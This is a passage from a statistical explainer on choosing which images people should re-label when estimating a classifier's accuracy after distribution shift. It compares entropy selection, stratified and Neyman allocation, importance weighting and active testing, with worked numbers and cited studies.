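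### Ambiguous images

Some images have high entropy because their correct label is ambiguous. Träuble and colleagues give the example of a picture that could show either a zucchini or a cucumber. It comes from Lucas Beyer and colleagues' 2020 re-assessment of ImageNet's labels, which allowed an image to have more than one valid label. Entropy selection could choose such a picture repeatedly without the new labels adding any information.

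The remedy that Träuble and colleagues suggest is to divide the uncertainty into a part that more labels can reduce and a part that they cannot. Suppose f is the unknown share of people who would call a picture a zucchini. Then

entropy of the average f = average entropy at each possible f + information that labels give about f.

Suppose one picture is ambiguous, and we know that f is 0.5. The total label entropy is 0.69 nats, all of it in the middle term, and asking a person tells us nothing about f. Another picture is clear to any person but hard for the classifiers, so f is either 0 or 1 with equal probability. The total label entropy is again 0.69 nats, but all of it is in the last term, and one person's answer tells us whether f is 0 or 1.

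The reducible part of the uncertainty is usually called epistemic, and the irreducible part aleatoric. Träuble and colleagues define the terms this way, but then recommend re-evaluating only the images with high aleatoric uncertainty, which they equate with high expected information gain. Information gain measures the reducible part, so the word there should be "epistemic".

An ambiguous image can be selected for labelling many times if the method treats people as fallible, but if it treats one label as the truth, the entropy drops to zero and the image never returns. Suppose the method assumes that people are right 95% of the time, starts with a 50:50 split between two answers, and asks for labels until one answer has a probability of at least 99%. This requires a lead of two votes. A clear image reaches that lead after 2.2 labels on average, and an image on which people are evenly split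 reaches it after four. For the evenly split image, the posterior then gives a probability of 99.7% to an answer that half of all people would reject.

There are practical ways to limit the waste. *Fine-tuning Vision Classifiers On A Budget* (2024) sets a limit on labels so that very difficult images cannot use up the budget. *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints* (2021) builds the correction into the ranking. Its score for an image is

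−Σₖ lₖ ln pₖ − entropy of p,

where lₖ is the share of the labels collected so far that name class k, and pₖ is a model's probability for that class. Suppose two pictures both carry the label "zucchini". For the first picture, the model gives zucchini and cucumber 0.5 each, and the score is 0.69 − 0.69 = 0. For the second it gives cucumber 0.95, and the score is 3.00 − 0.20 = 2.80. Entropy selection would choose the ambiguous picture first, but this score chooses the one whose label is probably wrong. In simulations on natural photographs and chest X-rays, this kind of ranking needed substantially fewer labels than random selection to correct the same errors.

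An accuracy estimate has to include ambiguous images, even though skipping them makes sense when the aim is better labels. If a tenth of the target images are ambiguous and the classifier matches the official label on half of them, they account for five percentage points of error. Kossen and colleagues tested this with a Bayesian neural network on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Choosing images by the reducible part of the uncertainty gave worse estimates of the network's performance than choosing them by the total uncertainty.

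The definition of accuracy also matters. If "zucchini" and "cucumber" are both acceptable labels for an image, a classifier that gives either one is right. People can settle such an image immediately if they are asked whether the prediction is acceptable rather than which single label is best.

### Label entropy and the chance that a prediction is right

An accuracy estimate depends only on whether the deployed classifier's prediction for each image is right. Let q be the posterior probability that it is, written pₙ(ŷₙ) earlier. The variance of this yes-or-no outcome is q(1 − q), and a correct human label reduces it to zero. If the posteriors are sound, the best images to label are therefore those with q closest to 0.5, where q(1 − q) is largest.

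Label entropy also depends on something else. It splits exactly into two parts:

label entropy = [−q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)] + (1 − q) × (entropy over the other labels, if the prediction is wrong).

The bracket measures uncertainty about whether the prediction is right. The rest measures uncertainty about which other label is correct, which doesn't affect accuracy. The table shows how much the two rankings can differ.

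| Posterior | Label entropy (nats) | Variance of "the prediction is right" |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for the predicted label, 0.5 for one other | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 for the predicted label, the rest spread over 100 others | 2.52 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 for the predicted label, the rest spread over 999 others | 1.02 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 for each of two labels, neither of them the predicted one | 0.69 | 0 |

If a classifier gives its predicted label a probability of 0.6 and spreads the rest evenly over the other 100 labels, the entropy is 2.52 nats. Of this, 0.67 comes from uncertainty about whether the prediction is right, and 1.84 from uncertainty about which other label is true if it is wrong. The image has more than three times the entropy of one split evenly between two labels, but labelling it removes slightly less uncertainty about accuracy.

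The entropy rule can also select an image whose prediction has a 0.9 probability of being right ahead of one whose prediction has a 0.5 probability, although the variance of correctness is almost three times as high for the second image. Such cases are common under the diagonal shortcut. If the posterior gives the predicted label zero probability but is split between two other labels, a person's answer improves the label without changing the accuracy estimate.

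With two classes, such as pneumonia or no pneumonia, the second part is always zero, so the two rankings are identical. The difference grows with the number of classes and the number of plausible wrong labels.

Ranking by q(1 − q) costs nothing extra, since the posterior supplies q, but it is only as good as the posterior's calibration.

### Errors in the low-entropy images

If the posterior is correct, entropy selection is barely better than random selection. Suppose classifiers A and B from the earlier example agree on 7,000 of 10,000 images. The posterior probability that A is right is 0.949 on those images and 0.585 on the other 3,000, so the estimate of A's accuracy is 84.0%, with a standard deviation of 0.33 points. Having people label 1,000 images reduces the standard deviation to 0.31 points if the images are chosen at random and to 0.29 if they are chosen by entropy. This difference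 is too small to justify a more complicated scheme.

Human labels matter much more when the posterior is wrong, and the result then depends on where it is wrong. Suppose a shift has left A right on only 30% of the images where the classifiers differ, while the posterior still holds for the other images. A's true accuracy is then 75.4%. If instead the classifiers have come to share mistakes, so that A is right on only 80% of the images where they agree, and the posterior holds for the rest, A's true accuracy is 73.6%. The estimate is still 84.0% in both cases.

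The table gives the typical error in points after 1,000 correct human labels. In the "own image" columns, each label is used only as the truth for its own image. In the "group" columns, the images are split into those on which A and B agree and those on which they differ, and the labels in each group also replace the posterior for that group's unlabelled images. A group without labels keeps its posterior.

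| Where the posterior is wrong | No labels | Entropy, own image | Random, own image | Entropy, group | Random, group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| Where A and B differ | 8.6 | 5.7 | 7.7 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Where A and B agree | 10.4 | 10.4 | 9.4 | 10.4 | 1.3 |

Entropy selection beats random selection when the posterior is wrong about the images on which A and B differ, because it labels only those images. With the labels extended to the group, its error is 0.4 points, compared with 0.9 for random selection. When the posterior is wrong about the images on which A and B agree, entropy selection labels none of them, and its error stays at 10.4 points however the labels are used. Random selection reduces the error to 1.3 points. Compared with random selection, entropy selection can therefore lower the error by about half a point or raise it by about nine,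 and the user cannot tell which case applies without labelling some low-entropy images.

The case in the last row is the realistic danger when classifiers share training data, as the example with copies of A showed. Label accuracy suffers too, since wrong labels with low entropy stay in the data set, but that loss is limited because people still correct the wrong labels that the rule selects, and the labels they don't review stay as they were.

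### Tests on performance estimates

A few experiments have compared uncertainty-based selection with random selection for estimating a model's performance. They used different models, tasks or selection rules from the method here, but they are the closest evidence on estimation error.

Kossen and colleagues sampled test images with probability proportional to the entropy of the classifier's own prediction, then weighted the results to remove the bias from unequal sampling. They trained the classifiers on only 250 images and used benchmark labels instead of asking people to label the images. Compared with random selection, their method gave a better estimate for a Bayesian neural network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, but a worse one for an ordinary network on Fashion-MNIST. They suggest that the ordinary network represented its uncertainty poorly, whereas they had chosen the Bayesian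 network because its uncertainty was well calibrated.

They also used CIFAR-100 to examine which images an ordinary network's entropy misses. For some confident mistakes, the loss implied by the entropy was orders of magnitude smaller than the true loss, so the sampling rarely chose those images. An ensemble of networks trained separately on the same data caught most of them because its members made different mistakes. These tests used cross-entropy loss, which grows without limit as the predicted probability of the true label falls. In an accuracy estimate each mistake counts equally, so missing a few confident ones would do less damage. Missing a whole group of them, as in the example with A and B, would do just as much damage.

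To estimate accuracy, Kossen and colleagues derive a rule for sampling each image in proportion to 1 − q, the probability that the prediction is wrong, rather than by entropy. This rule also differs from ranking by q(1 − q), because their estimator averages weighted results from the labelled images and does not use the posterior for the unlabelled ones. An image that is almost certainly misclassified is therefore well worth labelling.

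More recently, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found the same weakness on a larger scale in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, which estimates how often a language model answers benchmark questions correctly. They based each question's chance of being chosen for labelling on a smaller model's entropy. With a budget of 100 labels, this did no better than random selection on any of the four benchmarks, one of which combined images and text. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure partly to overconfidence, which pushes the entropies into a narrow range near zero, so they no longer separate hard questions from easy ones. Measuring entropy over the meanings of the answers instead of the words did not help. The smaller model was sometimes confident on questions where the larger one was not, and the weights that corrected for unequal sampling magnified the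 resulting errors.

The only design that did better than random selection uses entropy to sort the questions into groups, then samples randomly from each group. The number of labels for a group depends on its size and on √(p(1 − p)) + 0.75, where p is the smaller model's average agreement with itself. The square root is the standard deviation of a yes-or-no outcome and cannot exceed 0.5, so the sum lies between 0.75 and 1.25. A question in the most uncertain group is therefore at most 1.67 times as likely to get a label as one in the most certain group, which keeps the design close to random selection.

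Only one of these studies involved a severe shift. In *A Planning Framework for Adaptive Labeling*, Mittal, Ma and colleagues (2025) estimate a model's error over a whole population when the labelled data come from one part of it, such as the patients whom doctors chose to screen. In a small simulation, the existing labels covered one of the population's four clusters, and each method could choose two more points to label. The table gives the average error of each method's estimate of the model's squared loss.

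| Selection rule | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|
| Random | 136 |
| The two most uncertain points | 162 |
| Most uncertain point, then update and choose again | 144 |
| Points expected to make the loss estimate most certain | 45 |

Choosing the most uncertain points was worse than choosing at random, though with only two labels the result is little more than an illustration. In a larger test on hospital records divided into 51 clusters, with ten batches of five labels, uncertainty sampling also did poorly and was sometimes worse than random selection. The task was regression, where the model predicts a number, so uncertainty was measured by variance, not label entropy.

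Mittal and colleagues offer two explanations, and both apply to images. The most uncertain points often lie close together, so a second label largely repeats the first. Uncertainty can also be highest in a region that contains few members of the population. For example, a faulty camera might supply 1% of a hospital's films and nearly all of the highest-entropy ones. Labelling those films would improve their own labels but add little information about the other 99%. The best rule in the table simulates the labels that a candidate batch might receive and chooses the batch expected to leave the performance estimate least uncertain. Unlike label entropy, this rule accounts for how common each kind of case is.

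## Why can entropy selection bias the estimate, and what corrects it?

Entropy selection has people label the images whose true labels are most uncertain, and the deployed classifier is usually wrong more often on these images than on the rest. The labelled images are therefore not representative of the target data. How much this biases the accuracy estimate depends on the assumptions made about the unlabelled images.

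### An easy group and a hard group

Suppose there are two classes and 10,000 target images. The deployed classifier is right on 95% of the 8,000 easy images and 50% of the 2,000 hard ones, so its accuracy is 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 50% = 86%. The hard images have the highest label entropy, so with a budget of 200 re-labelled images, entropy selection picks only hard ones. People re-label these 200 and find that the classifier is right on about 100.

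The raw average of the labels is 50%, which is 36 points too low. This is selection bias, and its size follows from a general formula:

bias of the raw average = (covariance between an image's chance of selection and its prediction being right) / (average chance of selection).

Here a hard image has a 0.1 chance of selection and an easy one has none, so the average chance is 0.02. The covariance is −0.0072, so the bias is −0.0072/0.02 = −0.36. Under random selection every image has the same chance, so the covariance and the bias are zero. Kossen and colleagues saw the same effect when they drew Fashion-MNIST images in proportion to a network's entropy. A plain average over those images clearly overestimated the network's loss.

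The posterior accuracy estimate avoids this mistake because it doesn't treat the labelled images as typical. If the posterior gives each easy prediction a 0.95 probability of being right, the estimate is 86%. Its standard error appears to be only 0.7 points, since 200 labels measure accuracy on the hard group precisely.

But the 95% accuracy on the easy images is an assumption carried over from the source data. If the shift has lowered it to 85%, the classifier's true accuracy is 78%. The 200 labels are all from hard images, so they are unaffected by this drop, and the estimate is still 86%, with a 95% interval of roughly 84.6% to 87.4%. Labelling all 2,000 hard images would narrow the interval but would not move it closer to 78%.

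### When Bayesian inference can ignore the selection

The statistician Donald Rubin set out in 1976 when an analysis may ignore how the observed data came to be observed. Let x stand for the images and the classifiers' predictions, S for the set of images selected for labelling, y for the labels people gave them, and θ for the unknown accuracies. Then

P(S, y | x, θ) = P(S | x) × P(y | S, x, θ).

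The entropy rule uses only the predictions and the stored confusion matrices, so P(S | x) does not depend on θ. That probability therefore cancels in Bayes' rule, and the posterior is the same as if someone had fixed the list of images in advance. This also holds when the rule chooses images one at a time using earlier human labels, because those labels are part of the observed data.

The argument fails if the selection uses information about the true labels that is not in the model. For example, if a hospital re-reads only the films of patients who later came back ill, those films will contain more cases the software missed than other films with the same predictions. A model that uses only the predictions cannot correct for this.

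Even when the selection cancels, the posterior can still be wrong if the model is wrong. The table compares the results from three models given the same 200 labels on hard images, 100 of which show a correct prediction.

| Assumption about the easy images | Accuracy estimate | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Their accuracy is exactly 95% | 86.0% | 0.7 points |
| All images share one unknown accuracy, with a Beta(8.6, 1.4) prior | 51.7% | 3.4 points |
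| They have their own unknown accuracy, with a Beta(9.5, 0.5) prior | 86.0% | 5.3 points |

The entropy rule is ignorable in all three cases, but only the last model gives a sensible measure of uncertainty. A true accuracy of 78% is 1.5 standard deviations from its estimate, while the other two models give that value almost no probability. Labelling more hard images would leave the last model's standard deviation at about 5.3 points, because nearly all of the uncertainty is about the easy group. Ten labels on easy images would reduce it to about 3.8 points.

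Label entropy is computed for each image separately, so it doesn't account for an error that many images share. Each easy image has low entropy, but all 8,000 depend on the same unknown accuracy, so an error in that accuracy affects 80% of the target data.

### Labelling images from both groups

One remedy is to fix in advance how many labels each group gets, draw images at random within each group, and weight the groups by size. Statisticians call this stratified sampling. If group h contains a share W_h of the images, has accuracy a_h and gets n_h labels, the estimate Σ W_h × (share right in group h) is unbiased, with variance

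Σ W_h² × a_h(1 − a_h) / n_h.

In the example, labelling 200 images chosen at random, without groups, gives a standard error of 2.45 points. Labelling 160 easy images and 40 hard ones, in proportion to the group sizes, lowers it to 2.10. The error falls because the number of hard images is fixed, whereas a random sample might contain 30 or 50.

The split of labels between groups is best when one more label would reduce the variance by the same amount in every group. In group h, that reduction is about W_h² a_h(1 − a_h)/n_h², so n_h should be proportional to W_h √(a_h(1 − a_h)). This rule is called Neyman allocation, after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. The product is 0.8 × 0.218 = 0.174 for the easy group and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.100 for the hard group, so the easy group gets 127 labels and the hard group 73. The standard error is 1.94 points, about the same as with 320 random labels.

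The hard group gets more than its proportional share, but it still gets only 36% of the budget. Entropy selection gives it everything.

Neyman allocation needs the accuracy of each group, which is unknown before labelling. If an overconfident posterior gives the classifier a 99.9% chance of being right on the easy images, the rule allots them only 40 labels. The estimate stays unbiased, but its standard error is 2.87 percentage points if the true accuracy on those images is 95%, and 4.59 if it is 85%. Labelling randomly chosen images would have given 2.45 and 2.93.

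Fogliato, Patil and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Efficient Model Evaluation through Stratification, Sampling, and Estimation*, compared these designs on 34 image tasks. They estimated the accuracy of CLIP, which can classify images without training on each task by matching them to text descriptions. They sorted the images into ten groups by the estimated chance that CLIP's prediction was right, based on either its own confidence or that of a larger version of CLIP. The table gives each design's mean squared error as a fraction of that from labelling randomly chosen images, so 0.5 means the design needed about half as many labels for the same error.

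| Data set | Proportional, own confidence | Proportional, larger model | Neyman, own confidence | Neyman, larger model | Neyman, larger model, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.74 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| ImageNet | 0.73 | 0.51 | 0.92 | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| ObjectNet | 0.72 | 0.45 | 1.06 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to fool classifiers) | 0.95 | 0.59 | 1.38 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
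| DMLab (frames from a simulated 3D environment) | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.09 | 1.55 | 1.01 |

Proportional allocation was never noticeably worse than random labelling, and sorting the images with a better model helped a great deal on most tasks. Neyman allocation was worse than random labelling on ObjectNet and ImageNet-A when it relied on CLIP's own confidence. Calibration largely fixed this, but Fogliato and colleagues calibrated on the true labels of a random half of each data set, which someone who can label only 200 images would not have.

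Fogliato and colleagues also tested Neyman allocation under distribution shift. They trained a classifier on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrated it on images like the training ones, and estimated its accuracy on images from a different distribution. Neyman allocation generally did worse than proportional allocation, and often worse than labelling a random sample of images. They advise caution with it when the target data may differ from the training data, which is the situation the re-labelling method is meant for.

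### Weighting each image by its chance of selection

Importance weighting corrects the bias without dividing the images into groups. Suppose each label goes to an image drawn at random, and image i has the chance cᵢ of being drawn. Let zᵢ be 1 if the deployed classifier is wrong on the image and 0 if it is right. Then the estimated error rate from n draws is

(1/n) Σ zᵢ / (N cᵢ), summed over the images drawn.

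An image that is twice as likely to be selected as the average image counts half as much when people find it misclassified. Over many samples, the more frequent selection and the lower weight cancel, so the estimate averages to the true error rate e, however poorly the selection chances were chosen. The only requirement is that every image has some chance of selection. Weighting cannot correct the estimate if all the labels come from the top of an entropy ranking, because the other images had no chance of selection and calculating their weights would mean dividing by zero.

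The chances determine the variance, which is (1/n) × [Σ zᵢ/(N² cᵢ) − e²], summed this time over all N images. The outcomes zᵢ are unknown, so replace each by its expected value 1 − qᵢ, where qᵢ is again the posterior probability that the prediction is right. Minimising Σ (1 − qᵢ)/cᵢ while the chances add up to one gives

cᵢ proportional to √(1 − qᵢ).

*Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this rule, in which an image's chance of being selected is proportional to the square root of its expected squared loss. Kossen and colleagues had proposed 1 − q, without the square root. The two rules would agree if the outcomes were known, because 0 and 1 are their own square roots. People would then label only misclassified images, and one label would give the error rate exactly.

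The square root matters when the outcomes are uncertain, because drawing images in proportion to 1 − q gives exactly the same variance as random selection, e(1 − e)/n, if the probabilities are calibrated. In the example, about 57 of the 200 labels would go to easy images, and about three of those images would be misclassified. Each of these mistakes would count 2.8 times, so most of the estimate's variance would come from whether the labellers happened to find two, three or four of them.

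Entropy gives a different ranking from √(1 − q), as these three images show.

| Posterior | √(1 − q) | Label entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 for the predicted label, the rest on one other | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 for the predicted label, the rest on one other | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 0.1 for the predicted label, the rest on one other | 0.95 | 0.33 |

The two scores are nearly the same for images in the easy and hard groups. But entropy selection gives a low chance of re-labelling to an image that the deployed classifier almost certainly misclassified, and still gives too high a chance to images with many possible alternative labels. With importance weights, these poorly chosen probabilities increase the variance of the estimate but don't bias it.

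The posterior can also serve as a starting point that the labels then correct:

estimate = (1/N) Σ qᵢ + (1/n) Σ ([prediction i is right] − qᵢ) / (N cᵢ).

The sum of the qᵢ over all the target images gives the posterior accuracy estimate. The other sum, over the labelled images, measures the posterior's error on them. If people label 200 random images, so that all the weights are 1, and the easy group's accuracy has dropped to 85%, they would find about 156 correct predictions where the posterior expected 172. The correction is −16/200, or −8 points, which moves the estimate from 86% to 78%. Fogliato and colleagues recommend this estimator to anyone who has already labelled a random sample, provided the probabilities are calibrated. With poor probabilities, it was sometimes much less precise than the raw average.

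If the posterior is right, the squared correction for an image has expected value q(1 − q), and the best labelling probabilities are proportional to √(q(1 − q)), which is Neyman allocation applied to single images. Ma and Candès (2026), in *Optimized Labeling Resource Allocation for Prediction-Assisted Inference via OPAL*, derive a similar variance for other quantities, such as the ratio of disease odds in two groups of patients. They warn that labelling by uncertainty can be brittle when the uncertainty scores are noisy, so their method learns a smooth curve that converts scores into labelling probabilities. In a test on chest X-rays that compared the odds of an enlarged heart above and below the age of 40, the method was about as precise as labelling nearly three times as many randomly chosen films.

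The next table gives the root mean squared error of each of these designs, in percentage points, for the example with 200 labels. The posterior still assumes 95% for the easy images.

| Design | Easy images 95% right | Easy images 85% right |
|---|---|---|
| Highest entropy, raw average | 36.2 | 28.2 |
| Highest entropy, posterior for the other images | 0.71 | 8.03 |
| Random, raw average | 2.45 | 2.93 |
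| Random, posterior plus correction | 2.10 | 2.77 |
| Stratified, 160 easy and 40 hard | 2.10 | 2.76 |
| Stratified, 127 easy and 73 hard | 1.94 | 2.79 |
| Importance weighting, chance ∝ 1 − q | 2.45 | 3.97 |
| Importance weighting, chance ∝ label entropy | 2.04 | 2.95 |
| Importance weighting, chance ∝ √(1 − q) | 2.04 | 2.91 |
| Posterior plus weighted correction, chance ∝ √(q(1 − q)) | 1.94 | 2.82 |

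Entropy selection with an unchecked posterior has the lowest error when nothing has changed. Its error exceeds that of random selection once the accuracy on the easy images is more than about three points from the assumed value. Most of the unbiased designs have errors within half a point of one another, so choosing an unbiased design matters much more than choosing the best of them.

### Active testing

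Kossen and colleagues call the weighted approach active testing. In practice people never label the same image twice, so they use an estimator, known as LURE, that adjusts the weights for drawing without replacement. For the m-th of M labels, drawn with chance c from the images still unlabelled, the weight is

1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) c) − 1).

If every remaining image has the same chance of being picked, all the weights are 1. They are also 1 if people label the whole collection, and the estimate is then the exact average. In the example with chances proportional to √(1 − q), the first label would have a weight of 1.42 if the image were easy and 0.46 if it were hard.

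The method has to predict where the deployed classifier is wrong. The classifier's own entropy is low on its confident mistakes, so Kossen and colleagues train a separate auxiliary model to predict the true labels. They found that it helps more if the auxiliary model makes different mistakes from the deployed one than if it is more accurate. On Fashion-MNIST, with only 250 training images, a random forest (a model made of many decision trees) was the best auxiliary for a neural network, although it took less compute and was not clearly more accurate. On CIFAR-10, an ensemble of five small networks beat a single larger one. This is a reason to include different kinds of classifiers in the label posterior, trained on different data where possible.

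With 50,000 training images and an ensemble as the auxiliary model, active testing needed about a quarter as many labels as random selection to estimate the network's loss equally well on CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, and about half as many on CIFAR-100. It saved a similar share of labels when estimating accuracy on CIFAR-10. This is surprising because selecting images with chances proportional to 1 − q should save no labels if the ensemble's probabilities are calibrated. Perhaps the ensemble overestimated the chance of error on easy images, which would have brought its selection rule closer to the square-root rule.

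In later tests by Ashouritaklimi and colleagues, however, random selection gave more accurate estimates than active testing on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller ImageNet with 200 classes. They estimated the cross-entropy loss of simple classifiers built on CLIP's image features, using 500 labels from 10,000 test images and 1,000 repetitions. On CIFAR-10 the median squared error was 0.0025 for active testing and 0.0013 for random selection. They think their auxiliary model, a small Bayesian network, predicted the losses poorly, so the weights added variance. The weights guarantee an unbiased estimate, but whether active testing needs fewer labels than random selection depends on the auxiliary model.

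### Filling in the missing labels with a model

The weights can be dropped if the auxiliary model is good enough. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (Kossen, Farquhar et al., 2022) uses the auxiliary model to predict the deployed classifier's loss on every image in the collection, then averages the predictions. For accuracy, this is the posterior accuracy estimate with a neural network in place of the confusion matrices. The method retrains the auxiliary model on people's labels, which can change its predictions for images that nobody labelled.

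Their main experiment tested a severe shift. They trained a classifier on 2,000 handwritten digits with all the sevens removed, then estimated its loss on 60,000 digits that included sevens in their normal proportion. The classifier was right on 85.6% of them. Because it was trained without sevens, and sevens are about a tenth of the digits, they must have accounted for most of its errors.

The retrained auxiliary model gave better estimates than active testing and random selection. It worked best with a selection rule that favours images whose labels would give the auxiliary model new information, especially where the deployed classifier's loss is likely to be high. This rule selected mostly sevens at first, then other digits once the loss on sevens was well established. Sampling in proportion to expected loss kept selecting sevens almost exclusively, which worked well early on, but later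 the auxiliary model stopped improving on the other digits.

When combined with importance weights, the selection rule that had helped the retrained model made the estimates vary so much that they no longer beat those from random selection.

In a further test of the shift, Kossen and colleagues trained the auxiliary model once on the original digits and never updated it. With this fixed model, neither the filled-in estimate nor active testing beat random selection. The fixed model had also never seen a seven, so it could not estimate the loss on sevens. Confusion matrices from the source data have the same limitation after a shift, because they too reflect only the original data.

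Without a shift, a fixed auxiliary model did well. Kossen and colleagues trained networks on 40,000 images and used an ensemble to estimate their loss and accuracy on Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The ensemble used no test labels, yet its estimates of both had lower errors than active testing or random selection with up to 50 test labels. Kossen and colleagues still recommend updating the auxiliary model regularly, since the user may not know whether the data have shifted.

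### Combining the remedies

Marsigli and Lopez de Haro combine stratification and weighting. They give each group labels in proportion to its size, then draw images within each group with probability proportional to an uncertainty score raised to a power between 0.25 and 1. A power of 0.5 would match the square-root rule if the score were the probability of an error.

The table shows how many times smaller the mean squared error was than with random labels. The breast cancer data are tables of measurements, and the other two data sets are images.

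| Data set | Labels | Stratified only | Weighted only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 0.95 | 7.84 | 8.97 |
| MNIST | 1,400 | 0.99 | 7.82 | 9.27 |
| CIFAR-10 | 200 | 1.01 | 1.12 | 1.66 |
| CIFAR-10 | 750 | 1.21 | 1.62 | 1.59 |
| Breast cancer | 50 | 1.24 | 0.92 | 1.65 |

On MNIST, where the classifier was wrong on only 1% of images, 100 well-chosen labels were as useful as about 900 random ones. The gain was far smaller on CIFAR-10, where the classifier was wrong on 19%. As with entropy selection, a shift that lowers accuracy would therefore reduce the advantage over random labels. None of these experiments included such a shift. The results are also for settings selected from a larger grid, and someone without labels would not know which power or groups to choose.

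Marsigli and Lopez de Haro state a condition under which the combined method is at least as good as weighting alone. The easy and hard groups are a counterexample, because they meet the condition but the combined method has a standard error of 2.10 points, compared with 2.04 for weighting alone. The condition treats the average weighted outcome in each group as the group's error rate, which is correct only if the group's share of the labels equals its share of the images. Proportional allocation gives up the benefit of sending extra labels to the hard group, which can raise the standard error more than stratification lowers it.

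Ashouritaklimi and colleagues combine active testing with cheap provisional labels, such as those from a large pre-trained model. They compute the loss that each provisional label implies and its deviation from the average over the whole collection. They then subtract λ times this deviation from the true loss of each image that people label, and apply the LURE weights to the result. With λ = 0 the method is ordinary active testing. For any fixed λ the estimate is unbiased even if the provisional labels are bad, because the deviations average to zero. Good provisional labels explain much of the variation in the loss, leaving less for people to measure. If the implied and true losses vary by similar amounts, λ = 1 helps when the correlation between the estimates computed from them is above 0.5, and λ = 0.5 helps when it is above 0.25.

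They compared it with the approaches above and with active statistical inference, a related method by Tijana Zrnic and Emmanuel Candès. The table shows the results on CIFAR-10 with 500 labels. The last column is how often the intervals contained the true loss, which they should do 90% of the time.

| Method | Median squared error | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Filled-in losses (fixed auxiliary model) | 0.0026 | no interval |
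| Active testing | 0.0025 | 68% |
| Random selection | 0.0013 | 83% |
| Active statistical inference | 0.000098 | 98% |
| Provisional labels, λ = 1 | 0.00017 | 90% |
| Provisional labels, λ = 0.5 | 0.00010 | 90% |
| Provisional labels, λ estimated from the labels | 0.00012 | 89% |

The provisional labels cut the error by a factor of about 13 compared with random selection. The method also did best on CIFAR-100 and Tiny-ImageNet, though with λ = 1 it only matched random selection on Tiny-ImageNet. Trusting the provisional labels gave worse estimates than using them as a correction. These figures are for cross-entropy loss, and the gain for accuracy is probably smaller. The images also came from the classifier's usual test sets. Under a shift, worse provisional labels would increase the variance, but with a fixed λ they would not bias the estimate.

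### Keeping a random share of the budget

Both active testing methods give every image some minimum chance of selection. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues do this by drawing a share ε of the labels uniformly at random, so no label can count more than about 1/ε times as much as an ordinary one. The limit is 10 with ε = 0.1 and 2 with ε = 0.5. A badly wrong posterior can still waste labels, but it can't make the estimate depend on one image with a weight of several hundred.

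A user who wants to keep the plain entropy rule can instead split the budget, labelling some images chosen at random from the whole target collection and the rest from the top of the entropy ranking. In the example, the user sorts the labels from both parts into the easy and hard groups and estimates each group's accuracy from the labels in that group. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that the random labels fall into the two groups in their usual 80:20 proportion.

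| Random labels | Highest-entropy labels | Easy and hard images labelled | Typical error, easy images 95% right | Typical error, easy images 85% right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 160 and 40 | 2.10 | 2.76 |
| 150 | 50 | 120 and 80 | 1.95 | 2.84 |
| 100 | 100 | 80 and 120 | 2.15 | 3.32 |
| 50 | 150 | 40 and 160 | 2.87 | 4.59 |

Choosing three quarters of the labelled images at random comes very close to the best possible split of 127 and 73. Choosing one quarter at random gives a worse estimate than choosing them all at random, though it would still reveal a large drop in accuracy. The randomly chosen images also help check the assumption that the classifier is still right on 95% of the easy images. Of 120 easy images, it should get about 6 wrong if the assumption holds and about 18 wrong if its accuracy on them has dropped to 85%.

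Labelling the entropy-selected images mainly improves the stored labels. If these are the deployed classifier's predictions, spending all 200 labels on hard images corrects about 100 of them and raises label accuracy from 86% to 87%. Labelling 200 random images corrects about 28, and the 150:50 split corrects about 46. Compared with labelling only hard images, the split lowers label accuracy by roughly half a point, but its accuracy estimate can reveal a change in the easy images.

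The user has to record how each image was chosen. Averaging all the labels from the 150:50 split would give 77% instead of 86%, because the sample contains twice as many hard images as it should.

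## How can the estimate keep up when the data go on changing?

So far, the target images have been a fixed collection that people label once. But a classifier in use receives new images every week, and its accuracy can keep drifting after the first check. A hospital that estimated accuracy in January needs to know how far it can still rely on that estimate in March, and how many new labels it needs to update it.

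### What carries over from week to week

A running estimate uses each week's posteriors for the stored images' labels and the classifiers' accuracies as the next week's priors, but only the accuracies go out of date. An X-ray that showed pneumonia in January still shows it in March, unless doctors have changed the diagnostic criteria. But a confusion matrix from January describes how a classifier did on the kind of X-ray that arrived in January, and that kind may have stopped arriving.

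Träuble and colleagues let new images join the collection at any time with a uniform prior. A new image then has the highest possible entropy, so the entropy rule selects it first. In monitoring, though, the deployed classifier labels every new image at once. In the cat, dog and fox example, this lowers the image's entropy from 1.10 to 0.64 nats, below the 0.87 of any old image on which A and B differ. People would then spend their time on disputed images from months ago, which help little in estimating current accuracy. Restricting the queue to current images avoids this. The posterior accuracy estimate should also average over current images only, since averaging over everything stored since January would estimate accuracy for that whole period.

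### A classifier that loses two points a week

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 90% in the first week and falls by two points a week, reaching 72% in the tenth. People label 50 random images each week. Updating a Beta distribution with each week's counts, and never discarding any, gives an estimate in the tenth week of roughly 81%, the average accuracy over all ten weeks. The standard error is 1.8 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 78% to 84%, well above the current accuracy of 72%.

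A sliding window uses only the most recent labels. Labels from the last three weeks give an accuracy estimate of 74%, with a standard error of 3.6 points. This estimate is noisier but much closer to the truth.

Discounting keeps all the labels but gives the old ones less weight. Before adding the new week's k right predictions out of 50, the user multiplies both Beta counts by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

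α becomes γα + k, and β becomes γβ + 50 − k.

With γ = 0.5, last week's labels count half as much as this week's, and those from the week before count a quarter as much. The old and new labels together never count for more than 100 fresh ones. The table compares these choices in week ten, when the true accuracy is 72%.

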